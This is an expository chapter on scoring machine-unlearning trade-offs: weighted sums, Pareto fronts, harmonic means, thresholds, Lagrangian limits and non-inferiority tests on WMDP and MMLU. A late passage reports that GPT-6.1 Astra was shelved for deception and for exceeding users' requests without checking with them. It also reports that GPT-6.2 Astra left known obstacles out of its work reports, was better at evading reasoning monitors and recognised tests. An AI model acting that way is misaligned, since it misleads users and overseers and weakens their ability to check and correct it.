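The weight w lies between 0 and 1.

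### The exchange rate behind a weight

Suppose a stronger setting adds one point to F and takes x points from U. The score changes by w − (1 − w) × x, which is zero when

x = w / (1 − w)

The weight on forgetting sets the exchange rate, the number of points of capability that one point of forgetting is worth. At a weight of 0.5, one point of forgetting is worth one point of capability. At 0.75 it is worth three points, and at 0.2 it is worth a quarter of a point.

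An exchange rate is easier to judge than a weight. In the invented example from the background section, moving from A to B lowers the WMDP biology score by 18 points and the MMLU score by 3. Moving from B to D lowers them by another 13 and 16 points, respectively. B is therefore the best choice for anyone who would give up between 0.17 (3/18) and 1.23 (16/13) MMLU points to remove one WMDP point. A developer can choose B without a precise weight if they are confident that their own rate lies in that wide range.

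A weighted sum applies the same rate at every level. It gives a fall in WMDP from 60% to 50% the same credit as a fall from 40% to 30%, although the invented four-step and ten-step projects showed that equal falls can remove very different amounts of risk. If there is evidence about how scores relate to harm, an analyst can convert the scores to estimated risk before adding them. (A hard limit on capability also implies an exchange rate, but one that depends on the available options.)

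### Weights and ranges

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa explain in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a standard textbook of decision analysis, that a weight is meaningful only together with the range of the measure it multiplies. Saying that safety matters twice as much as capability therefore doesn't determine w. Someone who cares far more about safety than capability could still prefer a gain of 30 points on MMLU to a fall of one point on WMDP.

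Swing weighting is a way to choose weights that takes the ranges into account:

1. Find the worst and best level of each measure among the options. For A to D, WMDP runs from 58% to 27% and MMLU from 40% to 59%.
2. Imagine a model at the worst level on both measures, and decide which measure you would rather move to its best level. Give that swing 100 points.
3. Decide how many points the other swing is worth by comparison.
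4. Divide each number by the total.

Suppose a developer gives 100 points to the WMDP swing and 60 to the MMLU swing. The weights are then 100/160 = 0.625 and 60/160 = 0.375. The swing is 31 points on WMDP and 19 on MMLU, so one WMDP point is worth (0.625/31) / (0.375/19) = 1.02 MMLU points, and B has the best weighted score.

Suppose the developer drops D from the list. The remaining options span only 18 points on WMDP and 7 on MMLU. If the developer rescales both measures to these ranges but keeps the old weights, the exchange rate falls to (0.625/18) / (0.375/7) = 0.65, even though the developer's values haven't changed. Keeping the rate at 1.02 requires new weights of about 0.72 and 0.28.

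### When it makes sense to add

A weighted sum of two measures assumes that a given fall in risk is worth the same whatever the model's capability. With three or more measures, it also assumes that the rate at which someone would trade one measure for another does not depend on the levels of the rest. Decision analysts call this second condition preferential independence.

A weighted sum assumes that the exchange rate between two measures doesn't depend on a third, and unlearning can easily violate this assumption. Extra MMLU points are worth almost nothing in a chat model that can't write a coherent answer, such as Zephyr-7B after LLMU. A sensible exchange rate between WMDP and MMLU therefore depends on how fluent the model is, but a weighted sum of all three measures would still give such a model full credit for its MMLU score. Developers who find a dependence like this can set a minimum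 for fluency or use a formula that multiplies the measures.

### Pareto-optimal points that no weight selects

Suppose three models have the following values of F and U: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. Their weighted sums are

- (1, 0): w
- (0, 1): 1 − w
- (0.45, 0.45): 0.45w + 0.45(1 − w) = 0.45

Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the balanced model never gets the highest score. Yet it is the only one of the three that a developer might want to release, because one of the other two is useless and the other has forgotten nothing.

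On a graph, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and w sets its slope. The winner is the last point the line touches as it moves outward. The balanced model lies behind the line between the other two models, in a dent that makes the front non-convex. For any w, the moving line reaches at least one of those two after passing the balanced model, so the balanced model never wins. The usual reference for this result is Das and Dennis (1997), *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives for Pareto Set Generation in Multicriteria Optimization Problems*. They also showed that evenly spaced weights need not give evenly spaced points on the front.

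If each of the two extreme models served half of all requests, someone looking for hazardous help could repeat a request until the unsafe model answered it, even though the mix would average 0.5 on both measures and so seems to beat the balanced model.

The problem is worse in training than in selection, because a developer who trains only on weighted sums may never produce the balanced model. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this argument about language models trained with several rewards in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. They rewarded a model for accurate, short and clear solutions to mathematics problems, and increased the total reward whenever a checkpoint extended the Pareto front. In one experiment, average accuracy across the front rose from 83.2% to 85.0%, while solutions became shorter and clearer. With equal weights, it fell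 from 83.2% to 82.5%. This version of their method never changes the ratios between the weights, so its gains are weak evidence that dents in the front were the problem. A second version, which changes the ratios during training, also did better than fixed weights.

A point on the front that no weight selects is sometimes a poor choice. *Learning What to Forget* tests unlearning methods on RWKU, a benchmark in which models must forget facts about public figures. DPO lowered the score on the forget set by 12.3% and the score on the retain set by 17.0%. It is on the front because every other unlearning method tested did more damage to the retain set. The paper's own method, ATWU, lowered the forget score by 81.4% and the retain score by 22.7%.

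- DPO beats the untouched model only if a point of forgetting is worth more than 17.0 / 12.3 = 1.38 points of retention.
- DPO beats ATWU only if a point of forgetting is worth less than (22.7 − 17.0) / (81.4 − 12.3) = 0.08 points of retention.

No exchange rate meets both conditions, and it is hard to think of a developer who would want DPO here.

### How an irrelevant entry can reverse a ranking

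Analysts often rescale each measure before adding, so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0. A method's rescaled scores then depend on which other methods are in the comparison. The example below uses invented methods, with a weight of 0.6 on forgetting and 0.4 on capability.

| Method | Forgetting | Capability | Score with only P and Q | Score with R included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
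| Q | 60 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| R | 0 | 55 | – | 0.20 |

P beats Q until R is added, and then Q beats P. R comes last and Q dominates it, so it should not affect the choice between P and Q. But adding R widens the range of forgetting from 20 points to 80, which raises Q's rescaled forgetting score from 0 to (60 − 0)/80 = 0.75. The exchange rate falls from (0.6/20) / (0.4/10) = 0.75 to (0.6/80) / (0.4/10) = 0.19, although the weights are the same.

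A researcher could exploit this by adding a very weak baseline to a comparison, or just as easily add one by accident. Using fixed reference points, such as the original model's score and chance level, prevents the problem.

### Products, harmonic means and differences

Three other formulas are common in research on unlearning. With F and U both on a scale from 0 to 1, they are

- product: F × U
- harmonic mean: 2FU / (F + U)
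- gain minus damage: F − (1 − U)

Gain minus damage equals F + U − 1, so it ranks models as a plain average does. Under the product, a small gain in forgetting offsets a capability loss U/F times as large, and under the harmonic mean it offsets a loss (U/F)² times as large. Both ratios shrink as forgetting rises and capability falls, so these two scores favour balanced models. They would select the (0.45, 0.45) model, which no weighted sum can select.

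They can still disagree with each other, as with these three invented models:

| Model | F | U | Plain average | Product | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.571 |
| H | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.685 | 0.442 | 0.645 |
| J | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.660 | 0.436 | 0.660 |

The plain average selects G, the product selects H and the harmonic mean selects J, so choosing a formula is as much a value judgment as choosing a weight.

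### What untouched and destroyed models score

A quick way to test a score is to calculate it for an unmodified model (F = 0, U = 1) and for a model that has lost all useful ability (F = 1, U = 0). A plain average gives both models 0.5. The product, the harmonic mean and gain minus damage give both 0, which is more sensible. But published scores define F and U in different ways, and some fail this test.

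- Dorna and colleagues take the harmonic mean of forgetting, usefulness and privacy. Their privacy score reflects how closely membership-inference results match those of a model that never saw the forget set. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, also take a harmonic mean of these three.
- Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, multiply forgetting by retained capability after correcting both for chance. They call the result S-unlearning.
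- Unlearning Quality, the main score in *Learning What to Forget*, is the percentage fall on the forget set minus the percentage fall on the retain set, with negative results set to 0.
- Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, describe the 2023 NeurIPS competition, which multiplied forgetting quality by two accuracy ratios.

| Score | Untouched model | Destroyed model |
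|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, Dorna and colleagues | 0.00 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean, Choi and colleagues | 0.07 to 0.18 | 0 |
| S-unlearning on WMDP | 0.27 to 0.30 | 0 |
| Unlearning Quality | 0 | 0 |
| NeurIPS competition | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |

The scores for destroyed models follow from the formulas, as do both entries for the competition.

S-unlearning gives untouched models the most credit because it measures forgetting from a perfect WMDP score, not from the original model's score. A model therefore gets credit for every question it could never answer. For example, an untouched model with 60% on WMDP and 65% on MMLU would score

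(1 − 0.35/0.75) × (0.40/0.75) = 0.28

On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, RMU scored 0.29 and 0.30, the same as the untouched models. A reader who saw only RMU's scores might think it had improved them. Scores also aren't comparable across models. In a version of the test for toxic language, untouched Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.43, the same as Llama-3.1-8B after Atil and colleagues applied toxicity unlearning to it.

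The formula does penalize a model that has lost its general capabilities. On WMDP, the same researchers' method scored 0.00 on Llama-3.1-8B, which implies that the model's MMLU score had fallen to about chance.

The two harmonic means show that a shared formula doesn't make scores comparable. Both papers include a Llama model with 1 billion parameters that was trained without data on the same 10% of invented authors. Dorna and colleagues give it 0.58, while Choi and colleagues give it 0.72. The difference comes mainly from their forgetting scores for the model, which are 0.31 and 0.65 respectively.

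Unlearning Quality gives 0 to both extremes, but setting negative results to 0 hides some harm. DPO's result on RWKU, 12.3 − 17.0 = −4.7, becomes 0, the same as doing nothing. The score also doesn't measure damage outside the retain set. On facts about invented authors, JensUn scored 88.3 and RMU scored 85.9, but on everyday instructions JensUn's model won only 11% of comparisons with the original model, while RMU's won 50.5%. JensUn won 48% in one of Singh and colleagues' tests, so the low win rate may depend on the settings. *Learning What to Forget* lists the win rates beside the score, and someone choosing a model should look at both.

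### The NeurIPS competition's formula

The 2023 competition was an early attempt to combine forgetting, usefulness and speed in one ranking. It drew nearly 1,200 teams. They had to make an image classifier that estimated people's ages forget the photographs of some of those people, about 2% of the training data. The final score was

forgetting quality × (accuracy on the retain set / retrained model's accuracy) × (accuracy on the test set / retrained model's accuracy)

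If an entry kept 95% of the retrained model's accuracy on both sets, the ratios would lower its score by about 10% (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90). An algorithm had to finish within roughly 20% of the time retraining would take, but finishing faster than that did not raise its score.

To measure forgetting quality, the organisers compared 512 unlearned models with 512 retrained ones. For each forgotten photograph, they looked for the simple rule that best told the two groups apart from their outputs. They then converted the rule's error rates into a number, ε, which was approximately log((1 − e)/e) when both kinds of error occurred at the same rate, e. Each step of 0.5 up in ε halved the points for that photograph. An error rate of 30% gives ε = 0.85 and one of 10% gives ε = 2.20, which is three steps higher, so a photograph with a 30% error rate earned eight times as many points as one with a 10% error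 rate.

An untouched model would keep its accuracy, so only forgetting quality can lower its score. In the competition, all 512 runs started from the same trained model, and an algorithm that did nothing would have returned 512 identical copies. A rule could separate these almost perfectly from the varied retrained models, so the algorithm's score should have been close to 0. The organisers' later, more compute-intensive tests started from many different trained models, where an untouched model could earn some points on photographs that the original and retrained models handle alike.

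A destroyed model would lose on every factor, and the formula also penalised lesser damage. The entry with the best forgetting quality reset 99% of the weights in the network's main layers, and the accuracy ratios reduced its score more than any other entry's. The score is still in use, and *When unlearning is free* (Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) includes it among its four measures.

### How one component can decide a ranking

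Privacy had a large effect on how Dorna and colleagues ranked their eight methods. The table shows four of them and two reference models, with plain averages recalculated from the components.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Harmonic mean | Harmonic mean without privacy | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
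| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Never saw the forget set | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Untouched | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

Including privacy in the score moves GradDiff from first place to last and SimNPO from sixth to first. Under a plain average, GradDiff would come second, because its privacy score of 0.003 could lower its average by at most a third of a point.

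Without privacy, six of the eight methods score higher than the model that never saw the forget set, which scores 0.47 under the formula. (The paper prints 0.58 for that model in both rankings, but that value includes privacy.) If the aim is to make a model behave as though it had never seen some data, that model is the ideal, and a score that ranks six methods above it is measuring the wrong thing. If the aim is instead to remove hazardous knowledge, more forgetting than that may be welcome and the privacy score matters little. GradDiff's first place would then be more relevant, though Singh and colleagues found that much of what it seemed to remove came back after further training.

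Tuning the methods without counting privacy also favoured settings that forget more than the ideal model does. A version of GradDiff that forgot less might have ranked higher on the score that included privacy. Dorna and colleagues warn that different ranking schemes "can produce very different rankings" and leave open which is best.

### A score that favours doing nothing

Products are safe when both factors are things people want more of. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, instead multiply two things people want less of:

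score = remaining memory × loss of usefulness

Remaining memory is −log₁₀(p), where p comes from a statistical test of whether the model's answers differ from those of a retrained model. Loss of usefulness is a percentage of the original model's usefulness. Lower values are better for both measures.

An untouched model has lost no usefulness, so its score is 0 however much it remembers. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with 10% of the authors to forget, the scores are

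- untouched model: 20.78 × 0 = 0
- retrained model: 0 × 1.10 = 0
- the paper's own method, ETW: 0.492 × 3.471 = 1.71

The formula ranks the untouched model equal to the ideal one and ahead of ETW. It also has the opposite fault, because a model with no remaining memory would score 0 no matter how much usefulness it had lost.

Koh and colleagues were aware of such trivial scores and, when choosing settings, aimed to discard any model with remaining memory above 12 or a severe loss of usefulness. The memory limit excludes the untouched models when the task is to forget 5% or 10% of the authors. When the task is to forget only 1%, the untouched models' remaining memory is between 1.8 and 2.9, so the limit does not exclude them.

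On Llama-2-7B with the 1% task, SCN, which applies the forgetting loss only to nouns, has the best score among the unlearning methods, −0.808. Its remaining memory is 2.896, the same as the untouched model's. The score is negative because usefulness rose by 0.279%. When usefulness rises, remembering more improves the score. With the same gain and a remaining memory of 10, SCN would have scored −2.79.

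The paper's main comparison doesn't depend on this formula, because ETW does better on both measures. When the 1-billion-parameter model must forget 10% of the authors, ETW leaves less memory and loses less usefulness than any of the seven rival methods. Multiplying the share of knowledge removed by the share of usefulness kept would avoid the problem, because an untouched model would get 0 on a scale where higher is better.

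### The case for single scores

People who choose among models without a formula still trade risk against capability, but others can't see the rate they use. A weighted sum makes the rate explicit, so a critic can argue that 1.02 MMLU points per WMDP point is too high and recalculate the ranking with a different rate. The critic can do this only if the analyst publishes the separate measures as well as the total.

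Automatic tuning also needs one number to maximise. *Learning What to Forget* tuned each method on the invented authors with 50 trials of a search program that used earlier results to choose the next settings. RMU then did much better than earlier papers had reported and beat several newer methods. Without a single score, someone would have had to compare every trial by hand, and might have given the paper's own method more attention than its rivals.

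A full evaluation cost about $180 in fees for the grading model, so the search used a cheaper score, which subtracts extraction strength on the forget set from extraction strength on the retain set. In a test on a smaller model, the FUNDIAL method almost matched ATWU on this score, with 0.712 against 0.717, but scored 35.4 against ATWU's 78.1 on Unlearning Quality. A developer can use a cheap score to narrow hundreds of settings to a few, but should run the full evaluation on those few before choosing one.

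## Thresholds and hard limits

A weighted sum lets a large enough gain on one measure make up for any loss on another, and a threshold rule does not. Developers usually fix a level on one side of the trade-off and optimise the other, which gives two mirror-image rules:

- With a capability floor, choose the lowest remaining risk among the models whose capability is at least u.
- With a risk ceiling, choose the highest capability among the models whose remaining risk is at most r.

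### What each rule can return

The table applies both rules to the invented operating points A to D. The unmodified model scored 65% on WMDP biology and 60% on MMLU.

| Rule | Choice | WMDP biology, % | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU at least 58% | A | 58 | 59 |
| MMLU at least 55% | B | 40 | 56 |
| WMDP at most 45% | B | 40 | 56 |
| WMDP at most 30% | D | 27 | 40 |
| WMDP at most 35% and MMLU at least 50% | None | – | – |

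The two rules can agree, as they do on B, but a floor does not limit risk. The floor of 58% selects A, the least dangerous model that passes, even though A retains 82.5% of the original model's above-chance score on hazardous biology.

A ceiling has the opposite fault. The 30% ceiling selects D, which kept only 43% of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU. A stricter ceiling could leave only models that write gibberish, and the rule would then select the best of those.

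Setting both limits prevents both faults but may leave no setting that meets both, as in the last row of the table. That is a useful finding, and the analyst should report it along with the near misses. B exceeds the ceiling by 5 points, and D falls short of the floor by 10. The developer can then try settings between B and D, look for a better method, restrict access to the model or hold it back. The developer can also argue for a different limit, but should do so openly, because limits don't constrain the choice if they are relaxed whenever no setting meets them.

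### Where a level can come from

The best-supported levels come from a model of harm. Suppose that, for the invented project with four independent steps, the developer will accept at most a 10% chance that the model gives adequate help with all four. The chance for each step can then be at most 0.1^(1/4) = 56%. In that example, a test score of 30% corresponded to a 40% chance per step and a score of 50% to a 97% chance, so the ceiling on the test score lies between 30% and 50%. The calculation is easy to criticise, which is an advantage, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. With two steps the limit would be 32% per step, and with five it would be 63%.

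A developer can instead require a new model to be no riskier than one already in use. The developer then doesn't have to estimate harm directly, but must assume that the existing model's risk was acceptable. The accepted level of risk can also change. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to a provision in OpenAI's safety framework that the company "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

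Thresholds can also come from laws and company standards, though these often leave the level vague. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal obligations, some of which depend on how much computing power was used to train a model. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines systemic risk as a foreseeable scenario in which one incident causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in property damage. This definition specifies how severe a harm must be to count, but a developer still has to decide what likelihood of such an incident is acceptable.

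OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not allow the release of a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". A model can therefore reach High and still be released with safeguards. What counts as sufficient is a matter of judgment. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

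Many thresholds used in research are conventions, such as 75% of the original MMLU score, a perplexity of 10 or 99% retention. They make papers easier to compare, but they have no particular connection to what users or potential victims would lose.

### What three floors permit

*SAEBench* (2025) is a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many separate features. Its unlearning test selects features that are active on hazardous biology text but rarely on Wikipedia text, and forces them to negative values whenever they become active. It then discards every result with an MMLU accuracy of 0.99 or less and reports the lowest WMDP biology score among the rest.

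The model, Gemma-2-2B, gets only about half of MMLU right, so 0.99 must mean 99% of the questions it answered correctly before the intervention. This is a very strict floor, but only for the subjects it covers, which include US history, geography, computer science and human aging. The test leaves out biology on purpose, so a model could lose all its ordinary virology knowledge and still pass. *AbsTopK* (2025) uses the same condition and reports one minus the WMDP score, so higher is better.

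A strict floor doesn't guarantee much unlearning either. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) compares several methods on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, including its own, DSG, which uses a sparse autoencoder. All five methods in the table would clear a 99% floor.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity, % | MMLU, % | Conversation score (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 98.91 | 99.46 | 7.39 |
| SSD | 98.91 | 99.19 | 7.25 |
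| SCRUB | 97.82 | 99.46 | 6.51 |
| RMU | 88.00 | 99.19 | 7.28 |
| DSG | 26.74 | 99.73 | 7.66 |

GA, SSD and SCRUB removed almost nothing, while DSG reduced the score to about chance, but the floor doesn't distinguish between them. It also doesn't reflect SCRUB's weaker conversation. SCRUB scored 0.88 points below GA on conversation despite having the same MMLU score, and the standard deviation across repeated runs was only 0.13.

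The MMLU percentages are all consistent with a test of 370 questions. On a test of that size, a 99% floor allows at most three wrong answers, which is how many SSD and RMU each had.

Looser floors allow more damage. Ramakrishna and colleagues set the SemEval floor at 0.371, which allowed a model to lose half of its above-chance accuracy. The best model within Khan and colleagues' perplexity limit of 10 still leaked 46.83% of the time.

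### The price of a limit

Every limit that affects the choice implies an exchange rate between risk and capability. The standard way to find it is to write a Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a penalty. If U is capability, R is remaining risk and r is the ceiling, the Lagrangian is

L = U − λ × (R − r)

The multiplier λ is the penalty for each point of risk. At the right value of λ, the setting that maximises L puts risk exactly at the ceiling. That value is also how much capability is lost for each further point the developer lowers the ceiling.

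Suppose an invented method can reach any WMDP score R below 65%, and the MMLU score that goes with it is

U = 60 − 0.01 × (65 − R)²

Setting the slope of L to zero gives λ = 0.02 × (65 − R), and R equals the ceiling.

| Ceiling on WMDP, % | Best MMLU score, % | λ, in MMLU points per WMDP point |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 56 | 0.4 |
| 35 | 51 | 0.6 |
| 25 | 44 | 0.8 |

Lowering the ceiling from 35% to 34% reduces the MMLU score from 51% to 50.39%, a loss of 0.61 points, which is close to λ. If the ceiling were above 65%, the unmodified model would meet it and λ would be 0.

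A developer can use λ to check a limit that came from another source. At a ceiling of 25%, the last point of risk reduction lowers MMLU by 0.8 points. The ceiling is too strict if the developer thinks that loss is too large for the reduction, and too loose if they would readily accept twice the loss.

In this example, a weighted sum that values one WMDP point at 0.6 MMLU points selects the same model as a ceiling of 35%. The two rules give different results once the trade-off changes. Suppose another model loses twice as much capability, so that the formula has 0.02 instead of 0.01.

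- The ceiling keeps WMDP at 35%. MMLU falls to 42%, and λ doubles to 1.2.
- The weighted sum keeps the exchange rate at 0.6. WMDP rises to 50%, and MMLU is 55.5%.

A risk ceiling fixes the risk and lets the capability loss vary, while a weighted sum does the opposite. The ceiling makes more sense if harm rises steeply above a known level. If harm rises gradually, it is hard to justify giving up 1.2 points of capability on one model and 0.6 on another.

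Limits can also select models that no weighted sum would select. Suppose three models have forgetting and capability scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). If capability must be at least 0.4, the second and third models pass, and the third is selected because it has the higher forgetting score. Under any weighted sum of the two scores, the first or second model would score higher than the third.

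### Training under a limit

Some training methods adjust λ automatically. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to compare answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model, which gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless answers negative ones. Training then maximised the average reward subject to a limit on the average cost. When the average cost was above the limit, λ rose, giving safety more weight, and when it was below the limit, λ fell.

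Three rounds of this training reduced the share of harmful answers from 53.08% for the original model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable multiplier with fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 on the penalty for harmfulness. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and moderate weights did not perform as well as the adjustable multiplier.

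Both measures could improve because Alpaca-7B had little safety training and was far from the Pareto front. Their improvement doesn't mean that safety involves no tradeoff. The final λ, like the weight in an unlearning loss, doesn't measure that tradeoff in MMLU points.

The average harm score can meet a limit even when some answers are seriously harmful. If nine answers score −2 and one scores +10, the average is −0.8, which satisfies a limit of 0. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their method penalises violations on each prompt separately, so that excessive caution on one prompt can't offset harm on another. It produced safer models than the methods they compared it with.

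Another weakness is that training only estimates the average cost from a sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They train against a pessimistic version of the limit, then test whether the finished model's cost is below the real limit with high confidence. On three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method usually produced models that met the limit. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the cost model, which may score harm incorrectly.

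### A score above the floor is not proof

The same uncertainty affects any test score, because the questions are a sample of all those that people could ask about a subject. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a 57% score on all 14,042 MMLU questions is 0.42 percentage points. For a score near 50% on the 166 virology questions, it is 3.9 points. The true accuracy is usually within about two standard errors of the score, so an MMLU score is accurate to within about 0.8 points and a virology score to within about 8.

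Suppose a developer requires an MMLU score of at least 57% and the model scores 57.4%. The model's true accuracy could easily be below 57%. To be 95% confident that it isn't, the developer should require a score 1.645 standard errors above that floor, which is 57 + 1.645 × 0.42 = 57.7%. For a floor of 45% on the smaller virology test, the same calculation gives a required score of about 51.4%, so small tests need either a much larger buffer or more questions.

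A developer who sets a risk ceiling needs confidence that the true risk is below it. Menezes and colleagues' small Portuguese model refused all 16 harmful prompts at one setting. But a model that complied with 17% of such prompts would refuse 16 in a row about 5% of the time (0.83^16), so this result can't rule out a failure rate of almost 17%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 299 prompts with no failures. Even then, the result would apply only to prompts like those tested, and attackers look for different ones.

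### A non-inferiority test

When a new drug is safer or cheaper than an existing one, medical researchers may run a non-inferiority trial, a standard method for showing that the new drug is not much less effective. They state in advance the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept, called the margin, and the new drug passes only if the whole confidence interval for the loss is below that margin. An analyst can test an unlearned model in the same way.

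Take Zephyr-7B, whose MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 57.0% after CUT, and suppose the developer had set a margin of 2 points. Both versions answered the same questions, so the calculation needs only the questions on which they differ. Suppose unlearning turned 600 right answers into wrong ones and 389 wrong answers into right ones. (These two counts are invented, but their difference matches the real fall.)

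- Loss: (600 − 389) / 14,042 = 1.50 points
- Standard error: √(600 + 389 − 211² / 14,042) / 14,042 = 0.22 points
- Upper end of the 95% interval: 1.50 + 1.96 × 0.22 = 1.94 points

The upper end of the interval for the loss is below the 2-point margin, so the unlearned model passes. But it is still measurably worse than the original, since the lower end is 1.06 points.

An analyst with only the two overall scores would have to treat them as separate samples. The standard error would then be 0.59 points and the upper end 2.66, so the same model would fail. This is a good reason to save the answers to individual questions.

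The method also guards against the common mistake of treating "no significant difference" as evidence of no harm. Suppose another intervention turns 20 right answers on virology into wrong ones and 12 wrong answers into right ones. The loss is 4.8 points with a standard error of 3.4, so the interval runs from a gain of 1.8 points to a loss of 11.5. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the model fails a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points because the benchmark has too few questions to exclude a larger loss.

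The number of questions needed can be worked out beforehand. Suppose the two versions differ on 20% of questions and unlearning has done no real harm. For an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 5 points, the test needs

0.20 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.05)² = 627 questions

That is almost four times as many as MMLU has on virology.

The choice of margin is a value judgment. Drug researchers often require a new drug to keep at least half of the old one's effect. The same rule would let Zephyr-7B lose 16.75 points on MMLU, half of its above-chance score, which few users would consider minor. Small losses, like small increases in risk, can also add up over successive versions, so the analyst should compare each version with both the original and the previous one.

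### Cliffs and tuning to the bar

A tiny change in a limit or a score can lead to a very different operating point. Among A to D, the rule selects B for any WMDP ceiling from 40% to just under 58%, so tightening the ceiling within that range loses no capability. At 39.9%, the rule selects D instead, and MMLU drops from 56% to 40%. No evidence about harm is precise enough to justify losing 16 points on MMLU over a tenth of a point on WMDP. Before applying a limit, an analyst should therefore check whether moving it by a standard error or two would change the choice.

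Limits also encourage people to aim just above them, and to some extent the rule itself requires this. *SAEBench* selects the lowest WMDP score among the results that pass. Because stronger interventions usually do more damage to capabilities, the selected result tends to be close to the floor, which makes it more likely than others to have passed by luck.

Trying many settings makes this worse. Suppose the floor is 57% and 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 56.5%. Each one has about a 12% chance of scoring at least 57%. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be

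1 − 0.88^20 = 92%

In practice, the chance is lower because every setting is tested on the same questions, so the errors are partly shared. The remedy is to choose the setting on one set of questions and test it against the floor on another.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Release decisions also involve thresholds, with much higher stakes. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that the company was scrapping the launch because its researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day.

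Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI needed to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

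Persistence makes an agent more useful, but may also make it more likely to exceed its instructions. A large enough gain in usefulness could have justified the release under a weighted sum, but not under a risk ceiling. Jain's mention of a bar suggests a ceiling, while the need for balance suggests a trade-off, so the decision may have involved both. When a company states its standard only in words, outsiders can't tell how far a model fell short or whether a slightly different standard would have allowed its release.

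*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model that OpenAI released in November. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry. Because of these ratings, the company applied its strongest safeguards so far, but it still released the model. Tests had also shown that the model was easier to trick into answering high-risk requests, so OpenAI adjusted the operating point by changing which of those requests the model refuses.

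On most tests of alignment, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which was already in public use. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores are a sign that alignment is getting worse, because newer models more often recognise when they are being tested, which makes the tests less reliable. If he is right, comparing a new model with an accepted one can fail to show an increase in risk.

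## Putting objectives in strict order

Once an option meets a threshold, a threshold rule gives it no credit for doing better. A lexicographic rule always gives credit for doing better on the most important measure, and uses the next only to break ties. Dictionaries order words the same way, looking at the second letter only when the first letters match. If remaining risk R comes first and capability U second, option x beats option y when

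R(x) < R(y), or R(x) = R(y) and U(x) > U(y)

### Exact ties are rare

If scores can take any value, two options almost never have exactly the same risk, so capability almost never affects the choice. Test scores move in small steps, so exact ties are possible but rare. Suppose two models both have a true accuracy of 30% on a hazard test of 1,000 questions, and their errors are independent. The difference between their numbers of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(2 × 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 20.5, so the chance of an exact tie is about 2%. In the other 98% of cases, the choice depends on chance, even if one model is far more capable.

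If risk comes first, the rule favours the most extreme intervention available. A model that refuses every request gives no harmful answers, so it ranks above an excellent model that gives one harmful answer in 10,000. Anthropic came close to this in one subject when it launched Fable 5, by diverting almost every biology question. If capability comes first, any intervention that lowers capability at all ranks below the unmodified model.

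### Why no single score can reproduce the order

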